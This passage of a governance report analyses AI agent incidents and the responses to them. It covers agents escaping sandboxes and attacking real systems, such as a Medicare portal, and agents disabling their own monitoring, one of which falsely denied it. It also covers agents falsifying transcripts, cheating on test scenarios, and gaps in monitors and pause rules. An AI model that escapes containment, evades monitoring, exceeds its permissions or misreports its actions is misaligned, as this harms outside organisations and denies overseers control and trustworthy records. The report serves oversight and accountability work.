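These numbers don't form a series. The total appears to fall between September and October, then quadruple in a month, and the fall couldn't happen if both counts covered the same thing. The complaint refers to a loss of control, while Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes the same 80 cases as escapes from containment. A model that invents earnings figures has not escaped containment or gone out of control in the ordinary sense. Bonta's number also depends on what OpenAI gave his office, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that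 he accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations. No court has ruled on these claims.

If Bonta is right about the 28 cases, the public had seen at most 35 per cent of the cases OpenAI knew about. That would be a failure of disclosure, but it would be little evidence of whether the agents had become more dangerous.

The dates of the cases are more informative than the totals. Most of the 19 cases published by mid-October happened in May or June, before the reforms. The reforms may have reduced the number since then, but OpenAI was also training its unusually persistent experimental models in May and June, and later cases have had less time to surface.

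### The Medicare portal and the disclosure deadlines

In one of the breaches, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

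Both judgements are reasonable. When an agent has entered an organisation's systems, the organisation needs to check its records, fix the weakness and decide whether to warn anyone. A delay of about three months postpones all of this, even if the agent turns out to have done little. It also leaves the portal's own risk assessment in force even though the event contradicts it.

On 16 September, OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing cases. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI has six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and Fried and Sabin report that these will generally be complex cases involving third parties. The company may publish a first notice before it has finished, but legal or security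 obligations can delay the details. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior leaders. According to OpenAI's November account, such disputes go to its Safety Advisory Group.

The Medicare breach would probably have gone on the slow track. It is reasonable to delay publication while somebody else's system has an unrepaired weakness, because attackers also read disclosures, but this does not justify a delay in telling the system's owner. OpenAI could set a separate, much shorter limit for privately notifying the affected organisation, counted in hours from when it has good grounds for suspicion.

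The deadlines also don't shorten the time it takes to notice a case. If OpenAI had discovered the October 2025 case only in September 2026, a six-day limit would have made almost no difference to the eleven-month delay.

### What Anthropic and Meta found

In a larger search, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models read, wrote and did, and found four incidents in which a model had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The overall rate of about one incident per 120 million transcripts means little because the total presumably includes a great many tasks in which no such incident could have happened. All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so a rate based only on transcripts from those evaluations would be far more informative.

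The partner told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them real access. They then attacked real systems while attempting their assigned hacking exercises. Mistakes by the people who set up the tests only partly explain the incidents. In a follow-up, Anthropic edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the targets were real, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked them anyway, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

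Anthropic nevertheless judged the incidents limited. Each involved a single copy of the model. None of these copies tried to hide its actions, and some tried to stop. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic also examined recent evaluations of unreleased models on its own systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke out of the company's sandbox to reach outside resources. It reports several configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a compromise elsewhere. A new classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so a false alarm means losing one task. If the classifier is accurate, this method is safer than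 OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which leaves the agent running while people decide.

On 9 October, Anthropic published a further set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a flaw in its software, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, and got around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It found minimal real-world impact and rated these cases as significantly less severe than the earlier ones.

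*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Withdrawing a permission is a stronger response than blocking each known misuse because it also prevents misuses nobody has thought of. However, tests without the live web may be worse at predicting how an agent will behave on it. The change also addresses only part of the problem, since some of the cases came from employees' own use of Claude, where many tasks need the web.

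Meta's case resembles the four that Anthropic found, in that both developers had relied on an outside tester to isolate the model. Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had reached the internet and hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the environment, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues had warned of blind spots where the components of a system meet. There are also blind spots where two organisations meet, because each can assume that the other has checked the connection.

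### Did the changes work?

The best evidence about OpenAI's reforms comes from a second failure in September, when its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap.

The isolation had failed again, two months after the company began strengthening it. In late May, people at OpenAI saw disallowed internet access and training continued, but in September the same kind of observation stopped work on the company's best models for 11 days. The reported reason for this pause was the model's behaviour, which makes it less likely that only a Critical rating can cause one. Still, this is one case, and OpenAI can't count the escapes that its monitors missed.

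OpenAI has also measured some safeguards directly. After the breach, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This properly compares the same task with and without those protections, but they existed before July, and OpenAI had left them off its internal evaluations. The result shows how much difference leaving them off may have made. It doesn't test the monitoring or the pause rule that the company introduced afterwards.

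In October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. The company said that this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These two cases matter because the August reforms depend heavily on monitoring, and the 30-minute rule only works if an alert arrives. The two cases show that the reforms had not eliminated such behaviour, but not whether it had become more or less common. We can't calculate a rate without knowing the number of tasks, and nobody has published a comparable count from before August. OpenAI was also monitoring far more of its agents' work by then than in the spring, when it might have missed the same two cases.

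The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of different developers' models in early December. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

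OpenAI's good result is consistent with its new training against cheating having worked, but a ranking of current models can't show improvement. To test for that, Gray Swan would have to run the same scenarios on OpenAI's models from before July, ideally including the prototype behind the breach. Even then, a large drop in cheating might come from general progress in training. Google's two models also differ by almost 55 percentage points, so a company's safety rules alone don't determine the score. Cheating on a test scenario is also only loosely related to what went wrong in July, when OpenAI's worst failures were in its monitoring and its decisions to carry on.

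A real before-and-after test would search both periods in the same way. OpenAI could take random samples of its agents' records from May and June and from October and November, matched for the type of task and the agents' permissions. It could then run one version of the monitor over both samples, plant examples to measure how many cases the monitor misses, and have reviewers judge the alerts without knowing which period they came from. This would give a rate of serious unauthorised actions per million tasks for each period. The company would also need to publish the time from each serious event to the first alert, and from the alert to the pause, because a lower rate wouldn't show that people had become quicker to respond.

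## Why do AI agents make the cycle faster and harder to bound?

The cost of a slow response depends on how many agents are running and how fast they act. If a fault affects every agent in a group, the number of actions they take before they stop is

actions = agents × actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which takes two actions a minute, such as editing a file or sending a message. The monitor takes 30 minutes to detect a fault, and staff take another 30 to decide what to do. By then the agents have taken 120,000 actions (1,000 × 2 × 60). If the off switch takes 35 seconds to work, like OpenAI's, they take about 1,200 more. These agents take 90 actions in less than three seconds, while the invented shop's agent handled about 90 foreign refunds in the two weeks before anyone noticed the broken limit.

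An instant off switch would prevent only 1 per cent of the actions. Detecting the fault in ten minutes instead of 30 would prevent 40,000 actions, or a third. But if detection takes a whole day, the agents take 2.88 million actions before anyone knows of the fault, and removing the half-hour decision would prevent only 2 per cent of the total. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission for weeks before the company recognised what this meant, so a faster off switch would have helped little. A company should measure all three delays (detection, decision and shutdown) before it spends money on shortening one.

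OpenAI had a shorter delay in September 2026, when one of its agents reached the internet from a training sandbox. The agent ran for two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). At two actions a minute, one agent would take 300 actions in that time, which one person could check in an afternoon, while a thousand agents would take 300,000.

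The formula assumes that the number of agents stays the same, but some agents can start others. If each of the 1,000 agents started one helper after half an hour, the group would take 120,000 actions while the staff were deciding, instead of 60,000. The formula also counts all actions equally. Most will be harmless, but a single payment or deletion can do serious damage. Stopping the agent afterwards is too late to prevent that damage, so the company has to check such an action before the agent carries it out.

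### What the assessment covered

When a company assesses an agent, it assesses a model with particular instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Suppose the database company assesses its agent in January. In February a customer adds a line to the agent's instructions, asking it to tidy up duplicate accounts. In March the maker of one of its tools extends the delete function to archived records. Meanwhile, the agent has stored a note that one customer approves deletions without being asked, and an employee has given it access to billing data for a single job and forgotten to withdraw it. The model hasn't changed since January, and nobody has released anything that would start a review.

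Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A tool that reads confidential records and a tool that sends email may each pass a review, but an agent that has both can send the records to a stranger. With 20 tools there are 190 pairs, and few companies will test them all.

Even an unchanged system can behave differently in a new place. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine business. A second version, with improved models and oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of The Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

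One remedy is a risk register that links each of an agent's capabilities to specific risks, as *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes. A tool with no entry in the register is a sign that the assessment is out of date. But an agent's instructions and memory may change many times a day, and a company that reopened its assessment each time would never finish. It could instead do a full review only when a change lets the agent reach or alter something new, and check samples of the other changes.

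The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so they didn't have to escape from anything, and some used that access against real people. Bhushan attributes the problem to agents being able to do more than they were authorised to do. If AISI had assessed only whether the sandbox would hold, it would have counted all 122 runs as successes.

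### What agents can now do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from AISI, catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to outside software. A language model sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it, or change something in the outside world. Human experts agreed with these labels 81 per cent of the time. Tools for changing things rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the 16 months.

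General-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole browser or computer, rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and 94 per cent of those downloads included the ability to act. General-purpose tools are hard to govern with a list of permitted tools, because an agent with a browser can do much of what a person can do on the web. By contrast, a company that allows a tool for transferring cryptocurrency knows what it is allowing.

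Most tools that let AI agents take actions support medium-stakes work, such as editing files. Finance is the exception, and the number of published servers (bundles of tools) that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures describe what developers install, which may differ from what agents do. Stein could match only a fifth of the servers to download counts, and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the bundle. Many downloads may come from developers trying out a server. The shift towards acting is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal, but the 65 per cent figure doesn't measure the share of agents' work that changes something. The study also doesn't track later changes to individual servers, so it can't show how often a tool changes after a company has assessed it.

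In a survey of deployers that Stein cites, 68 per cent still restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. That works for a few agents, but 1,000 agents taking two steps a minute would need 200 interventions a minute. If each took 30 seconds, the company would need 100 people on duty at all times. Automated monitors could take over much of this work, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than AISI had anticipated.

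### One anomaly, many owners

The shop could investigate its failed refund limit on its own because the fault lay in one connection between two of its systems. An agent's fault may lie in a model that thousands of other companies use, or in a tool from an outside supplier. Agents also use shared services and read what other agents have written, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. A false note in shared memory can mislead agents that start work after the one that wrote it has stopped.

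This makes causes harder to find. Gardhouse and colleagues call it a "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. If the database company's agent deletes the wrong records, the evidence may be split among four parties. The model's developer may have the model's outputs, the tool's maker a log of the tool's responses, the company the agent's instructions and permissions, and the customer the history of its own database. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of having kept what the investigator needs, the chance that all four have kept it is only 66 per cent. Makers of outside tools often fall outside the categories that the EU's AI Act regulates, so what they must share depends mainly on contracts. Agreeing before an incident on how long to keep logs is much easier than asking for them afterwards.

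The company must tell the owners of any systems the agent affected. If the agent had a browser, some of those owners may never have heard of the company, so the company needs a record of every outside system its agents contact. It should also tell its suppliers, because other customers may be running the same model or tool with the same fault. Only the supplier knows who those customers are, so the warning protects them only if the supplier passes it on.

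Somebody must then decide when the review is complete. Reading all 120,000 actions at ten seconds each would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks for one person. If the company instead reads a random sample of 3,000 and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one harmful action in 1,000, so there could still be up to about 120 among the 120,000. The company can use a sample to estimate how common the problem was, but not to show that every affected customer has been told.

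Some of the evidence may also be on other organisations' servers, which the company has no right to inspect. A review of agents may therefore have to end with a list of what nobody could check. That list is useful if the company decides at the start which agents, credentials and outside systems the review must cover, and counts the unchecked ones as part of the residual risk. Without that initial scope, the review will tend to end when the investigators run out of time.

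### Five ways to limit the exposure

Permissions that expire limit the damage even if nobody notices a fault. If the database company lets an agent delete records for four hours at a time, the agent can make at most 480 deletions at two a minute, compared with about 40,000 in two weeks. But employees have to renew the permission, and if it expires in the middle of a job, a customer's records may be left half deleted. The method fails when employees renew permissions without thinking, or when someone automates the renewal. Khan and colleagues would go further and check every action against current policy, so that a hospital's agent could open only the records of patients assigned to the clinician who made the request. The agent would then no longer go unchecked between renewals, but the checks would be only as reliable as the hospital's list of assignments.

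A cap on actions or spending also works without detection. If the group of 1,000 agents could make no more than 10,000 changes an hour, the exposure in the first example would fall from 120,000 actions to 10,000. The cap has to apply to the whole group, because a limit of $500 a day for each agent allows $500,000 a day in total. A cap will sometimes stop legitimate work, most likely on the busiest days. A cap on the number of actions also doesn't limit their severity, so it would still allow a single ruinous deletion. A cap on the size of each transaction is weaker still, because an agent that can't refund $240 at once may be able to refund $80 three times.

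Widening autonomy in stages limits the harm agents can do while the company has little evidence about how they behave. The company might start with ten agents that only propose changes, then let those ten make changes, and only then add more. In an hour, ten agents take 1,200 actions instead of 120,000. The benefits arrive later, which could put the company behind a competitor that doesn't wait. Evidence from one stage may also be a poor guide to the next, because an agent that has only proposed deletions has never had to deal with one that went wrong. Even a large number of actions can be weak evidence, since ten agents could take 3,000 in two and a half hours on one afternoon, perhaps all for one customer. The company should therefore require a variety of tasks and days as well as a minimum number of actions, and return to an earlier stage after a major change in tools or permissions.

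A safe state is a condition people can return a system to when something goes wrong. For the database company, it could be last night's copy of the data, with the agent's credentials revoked. Keeping copies costs money, and restoring one erases the day's legitimate work. If the company keeps copies for seven days and discovers damage 14 days after it occurred, every copy contains it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that rollback may be impossible when an agent takes irreversible actions. Delaying some actions keeps them reversible for a while. If detecting a problem and deciding what to do take an hour in total, holding outgoing emails and payments for 90 minutes leaves time to cancel them, though customers will complain about the wait.

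The last method is an automatic pause followed by a human decision to restart. False alarms stop useful work, and the method fails if managers treat the restart as a formality. AISI attached conditions to a restart, although people, rather than an automatic system, ordered the pause. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes to be made before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a reassessment of how AISI designs evaluations and their environments. AISI reported on 1 October that it had made these changes and could resume most of the work. Its conditions went further than OpenAI's repair of one fault before its restart in July. But AISI set the conditions itself and also judged whether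 it had met them.

A pause depends on monitoring to detect a problem, but expiring permissions and caps still apply when monitoring misses one. As models become harder to monitor, companies have more reason to rely on these limits.

### Should the response be automatic?

An automatic pause at the moment of detection removes the half-hour decision and halves the 120,000 actions. Even a well-trained person on call can't read an alert, understand it and act within a few seconds. Stan reports that US lawmakers are pushing for "kill switches", and the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. These controls do little if 1,000 agents keep acting while a person decides whether to use them.

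One objection is that automatic pauses stop useful work. Suppose each agent takes two actions a minute, each worth five cents. Pausing all 1,000 agents for half an hour then costs $3,000. If an alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being real, pausing them all is worthwhile only if it would avert a loss of more than $60,000. Pausing just the agent that set off the alarm costs $3, so it is worthwhile if it would avert a loss of more than $60. Narrow pauses are therefore cheap enough to automate in most businesses. But if the fault lies in the model the agents share, a narrow pause leaves the other 999 running, so the company also needs a rule for the group, such as pausing all the agents after five similar alarms within ten minutes. In a hospital, where a pause can itself hurt patients, the expected harm from pausing may outweigh the harm it prevents.

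A deeper objection is that automation replaces the judgement of the people on duty with rules written months earlier. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a kill switch needs triggers that people can anticipate and specify, and that people often won't be able to do this for agents working in novel situations. This objection is serious because monitoring exists largely to catch what nobody anticipated.

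A partial solution is a rule that describes what is allowed and pauses the agent for anything else. Such a rule can pause an agent that gets online without permission, even if nobody predicted how it would do so, and OpenAI now has one for its research models. But this requires a clear boundary between what is allowed and what isn't. AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, so the same rule would not have stopped them. To tell authorised use from unauthorised use, a monitor has to interpret what the agent is doing, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

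Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models' capabilities. If she is right, detection is the hardest part of the response, and automation speeds up the steps that follow it. That would justify spending more on detection, but it is a poor reason to keep the half-hour decision, which adds to the exposure whenever detection succeeds.

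Deciding in advance can also have advantages. People who write a rule during working hours can consult each other and consider outsiders' losses, which is harder for one tired responder early on a Sunday morning. But the rule goes out of date as the agent's tools and permissions change, so it should be part of the risk assessment, with an owner and an expiry date. It is probably best to automate pauses that are narrow and easy to undo, and to leave people the decisions that need an explanation of what happened, including every restart.

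### What regulators can know about agents

Regulation also struggles to keep up with agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that many of the risks of agents appear only in use and keep changing as agents meet new tasks and surroundings, while the AI Act relies largely on reports that companies make before a product goes on sale. Companies must update their risk assessments, but they can generally do so through periodic reports, which may leave out the most consequential things their agents are doing. Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer regulators to be able to see continuously how agents behave.

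The example group of 1,000 agents would take more than 500 million actions between two six-monthly reports. The Code of Practice's rule on material changes does little to help if the model's developer doesn't know that a customer has connected an agent to a payment system. The argument is therefore strongest for changes the developer doesn't see, which give agents most of their permissions.

Continuing visibility into what agents do would take a lot of resources. The EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that it has enough expertise on agents. They accept that better rules alone won't solve this. A live record of every agent's actions would produce more false alarms than an office of that size could handle.

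Reporting only changes in the limits on agents would be more manageable. A company could notify the regulator when it raised a cap, gave a large group of agents a new kind of permission, or restarted them after a serious pause. There might be a dozen such events in six months, and the regulator would learn from each notice that the last report was out of date. The notices would still omit any permission that an employee granted informally and forgot, as happened with the database company's billing data, because the company wouldn't know about it.

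## Can reassessment lower the standard, and who can check it?

A regulator told that a company has raised a limit still has to judge whether the company had a good reason. After the $240 refund, the invented shop's risk manager could have raised the refund limit to $250. The refund would then have been within the rules, and nobody would have had to fix the currency check. On paper, she would have reopened the assessment, revised it and recorded the result.

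A company that can revise its rules after every surprise can revise them to permit what it already wants to do. By the time of the review, its managers know which rule is stopping them and what they would have to give up to obey it, and they control most of the evidence. No single change has to be large. If a company raises a limit by half each time it exceeds the limit, and never lowers it, the limit after five revisions is 7.6 times the original. Normalisation of deviance then becomes written policy, and customers who relied on the rule may be worse off than if the company had never published one.

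But rules written before the evidence existed may be wrong, and refusing to change them is also unsafe. OpenAI's old monitoring plan left out the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, and keeping it for the sake of consistency would have been reckless. Some rules also turn out to be stricter than necessary, and a company that could never relax a rule would have a reason to publish only vague ones. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell whether new evidence justifies a company's change to its rules or is only an excuse for it.

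### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force when the breach occurred, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

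The framework describes the safeguards OpenAI expects to need for High models. If a model is Critical, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore set the Critical threshold in advance but left the standard for continuing development past it to be decided later.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI cited the breach and the Astra results, and argued that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document. OpenAI described new monitoring and isolation but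 did not include new wording for the framework.

OpenAI made its decision on Astra within 25 days of the first warning, before there was any replacement text. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and had good enough safeguards for release. OpenAI used almost the same definition of Critical as in 2025, so it had not moved the threshold to let Astra through.

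Critics can still object that OpenAI decided what a Critical model needed when it already had one waiting for release. It restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating. It had also continued smaller-scale work after a two-week pause. That work was consistent with the 2025 text only if Astra did not yet count as Critical or if the new controls already amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI decided both questions itself.

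In OpenAI's defence, the changes it announced in August made its practice stricter and took computing power and time. The old text was also too weak in the area where the company failed. It required safeguards against misbehaving models with High cyber capability for "large-scale internal deployment", and a test such as ExploitGym arguably isn't a deployment. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI had also moved long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, from the risks it tracked most closely to a list for further research. It considered its account of that risk too immature. That revision may have been honest, but it relaxed the rules on this risk, and fifteen months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

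OpenAI also published results from a test of Astra that could have produced evidence against release. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 per cent of tests on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, but if there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent by the rule of three. The test also checks for a repeat of July's failure, so a perfect score is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

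### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet apply the safeguards they required. The February 2026 version drops that unilateral commitment. It keeps a narrower promise to delay, which depends largely on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, and adds regular public risk reports.

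Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would be less able to do safety research on the most capable models. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage competitors and governments to adopt similar rules. If that has not happened, a rule that assumed it would is worth reconsidering.

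The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the dropped commitment as evidence. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The old rule had a practical advantage because it tied a defined level of capability to a decision to stop. Without such a point, risk can rise a little with each model without anyone having to decide whether to stop.

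The argument about competitors may be correct, but every company can use it. If three developers each refuse to pause because the other two won't, all three are right about the others and nobody pauses. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

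OpenAI's pause in August is some evidence that a company can feasibly stop alone, but it lasted only two weeks. A longer halt would probably require several companies to stop together. In September 2026, leaders of the main developers called for pacing frontier AI development, with outside evaluators inside each company as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they agree on enforceable limits, Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment will largely disappear, and whether it restores the commitment will be a good test of how much that reason mattered.

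### Telling learning from rationalising

A trigger fixed in advance prevents a company from choosing when to reassess. It works better if the company also fixes what must happen next and what evidence will allow work to resume. The FDA's change plans for medical devices do this. OpenAI had fixed a trigger and a halt, but not the standard for ending the halt. Anthropic had outlined all three, then removed the halt.

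Published reasons help only if readers can compare the old rule with the new one. A company could apply both rules for six months after a revision and publish every case in which they give different results. If the new rule permits 12 things that the old one would have stopped, and stops nothing that the old one permitted, readers will know that the standard has fallen, though they may still agree with the change.

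The evidence for a revision should also be of a kind that could have led to a stricter rule. Suppose that half of proposed changes are safe, and that a review panel approves 95 per cent of the safe ones and 90 per cent of the unsafe ones. An approved change then has a 51 per cent chance of being safe, barely more than the 50 per cent chance it had before review. If the panel approved only 20 per cent of the unsafe changes, an approved change would have an 83 per cent chance of being safe. A review that sometimes refuses is therefore more credible, and OpenAI's reports of holding back several models make its reviews more credible. Anthropic's argument about competitors is weaker by this standard, because a reckless rival is always a reason to loosen the rule and there will probably always be one.

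Someone without a stake in the release should approve the change. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management accepts or rejects its advice. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the most independent of the three, oversees those decisions. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that watches OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the foundation isn't exercising the oversight that its agreements with state attorneys general were meant to ensure. The campaign suggests that the foundation may lack the staff and access it needs, but acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

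Anthropic's earlier policy required its board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock. This is closer to disinterested approval, but consultation alone did not give the Trust the power to block a change.

In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) proposes that OpenAI's safety team be able to withhold approval for a restart and that the company record its evidence and reasons. This would have required someone to justify the 7 July restart. But the safety team works for the company, so its refusal would be more effective if outsiders could see when managers overruled it.

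By these tests, OpenAI's August changes look mostly like learning, because they burdened the company and made its practice stricter. Its decision to clear Astra is harder to judge, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Anthropic explained its change openly, but a company in a race would find that reasoning hard to disprove.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests how dangerous AI systems might become, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the breach. It published the evaluation on 26 June, the day OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the shared service. METR (2026) relied on remote access to the model and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, so it could not see the company's test infrastructure. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

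After the breach, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on site. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the first visit was planned to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about how it had put together its datasets and noted that the records were incomplete, for a total of six days.

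OpenAI chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which included the alert of 27 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not why employees had let the test continue. The terms also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. The investigators could not run the prototype that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

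Even this limited investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and roughly 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though always on a small scale. A company that reassesses its risks from such records needs to know that its agents may have altered them.

The three investigators had six days and about 1,300 very long transcripts. If they had split the transcripts and each read for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each one. They therefore relied heavily on AI models to do the reading, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, the model's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Critics objected to the reliance on AI models, the small team and the narrow questions. The reliance on AI models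 would be a much more serious problem if models tried to protect one another, but METR saw no specific evidence of this.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of the terms. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

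Dependence on OpenAI's goodwill may have mattered more than the redactions. METR acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the admission, but readers can't tell which judgments changed or by how much. As Singh argues, evaluators need protected access when their conclusions are unwelcome.

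METR has proposed a much fuller inquiry, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log every case in which an agent acted against its developer's or user's intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them. They would be able to run every model involved, interview employees and search the training data for earlier examples. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

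In such an inquiry, investigators would also check whether the developer's planned remedies addressed the cause, a question OpenAI had excluded from METR's work. METR accepts that the inquiry could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing a narrower first account sooner. The work would be considerable, since METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents across the industry. A model may also be out of use by the time investigators explain its behaviour, but if they trace the behaviour to the training method, the explanation would still apply to the model's successors.

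### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, as Anthropic had already done. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms of access differ, and most can see much less than an employee can.

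Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will see selected evaluations, many transcripts, safety documents and at least one internal model. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. The Safety and Security Committee will receive its full findings.

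However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, as it did the prototype behind the breach. If Transluce found another model like that one, the committee would learn of the danger, but the public wouldn't hear about it from Transluce.

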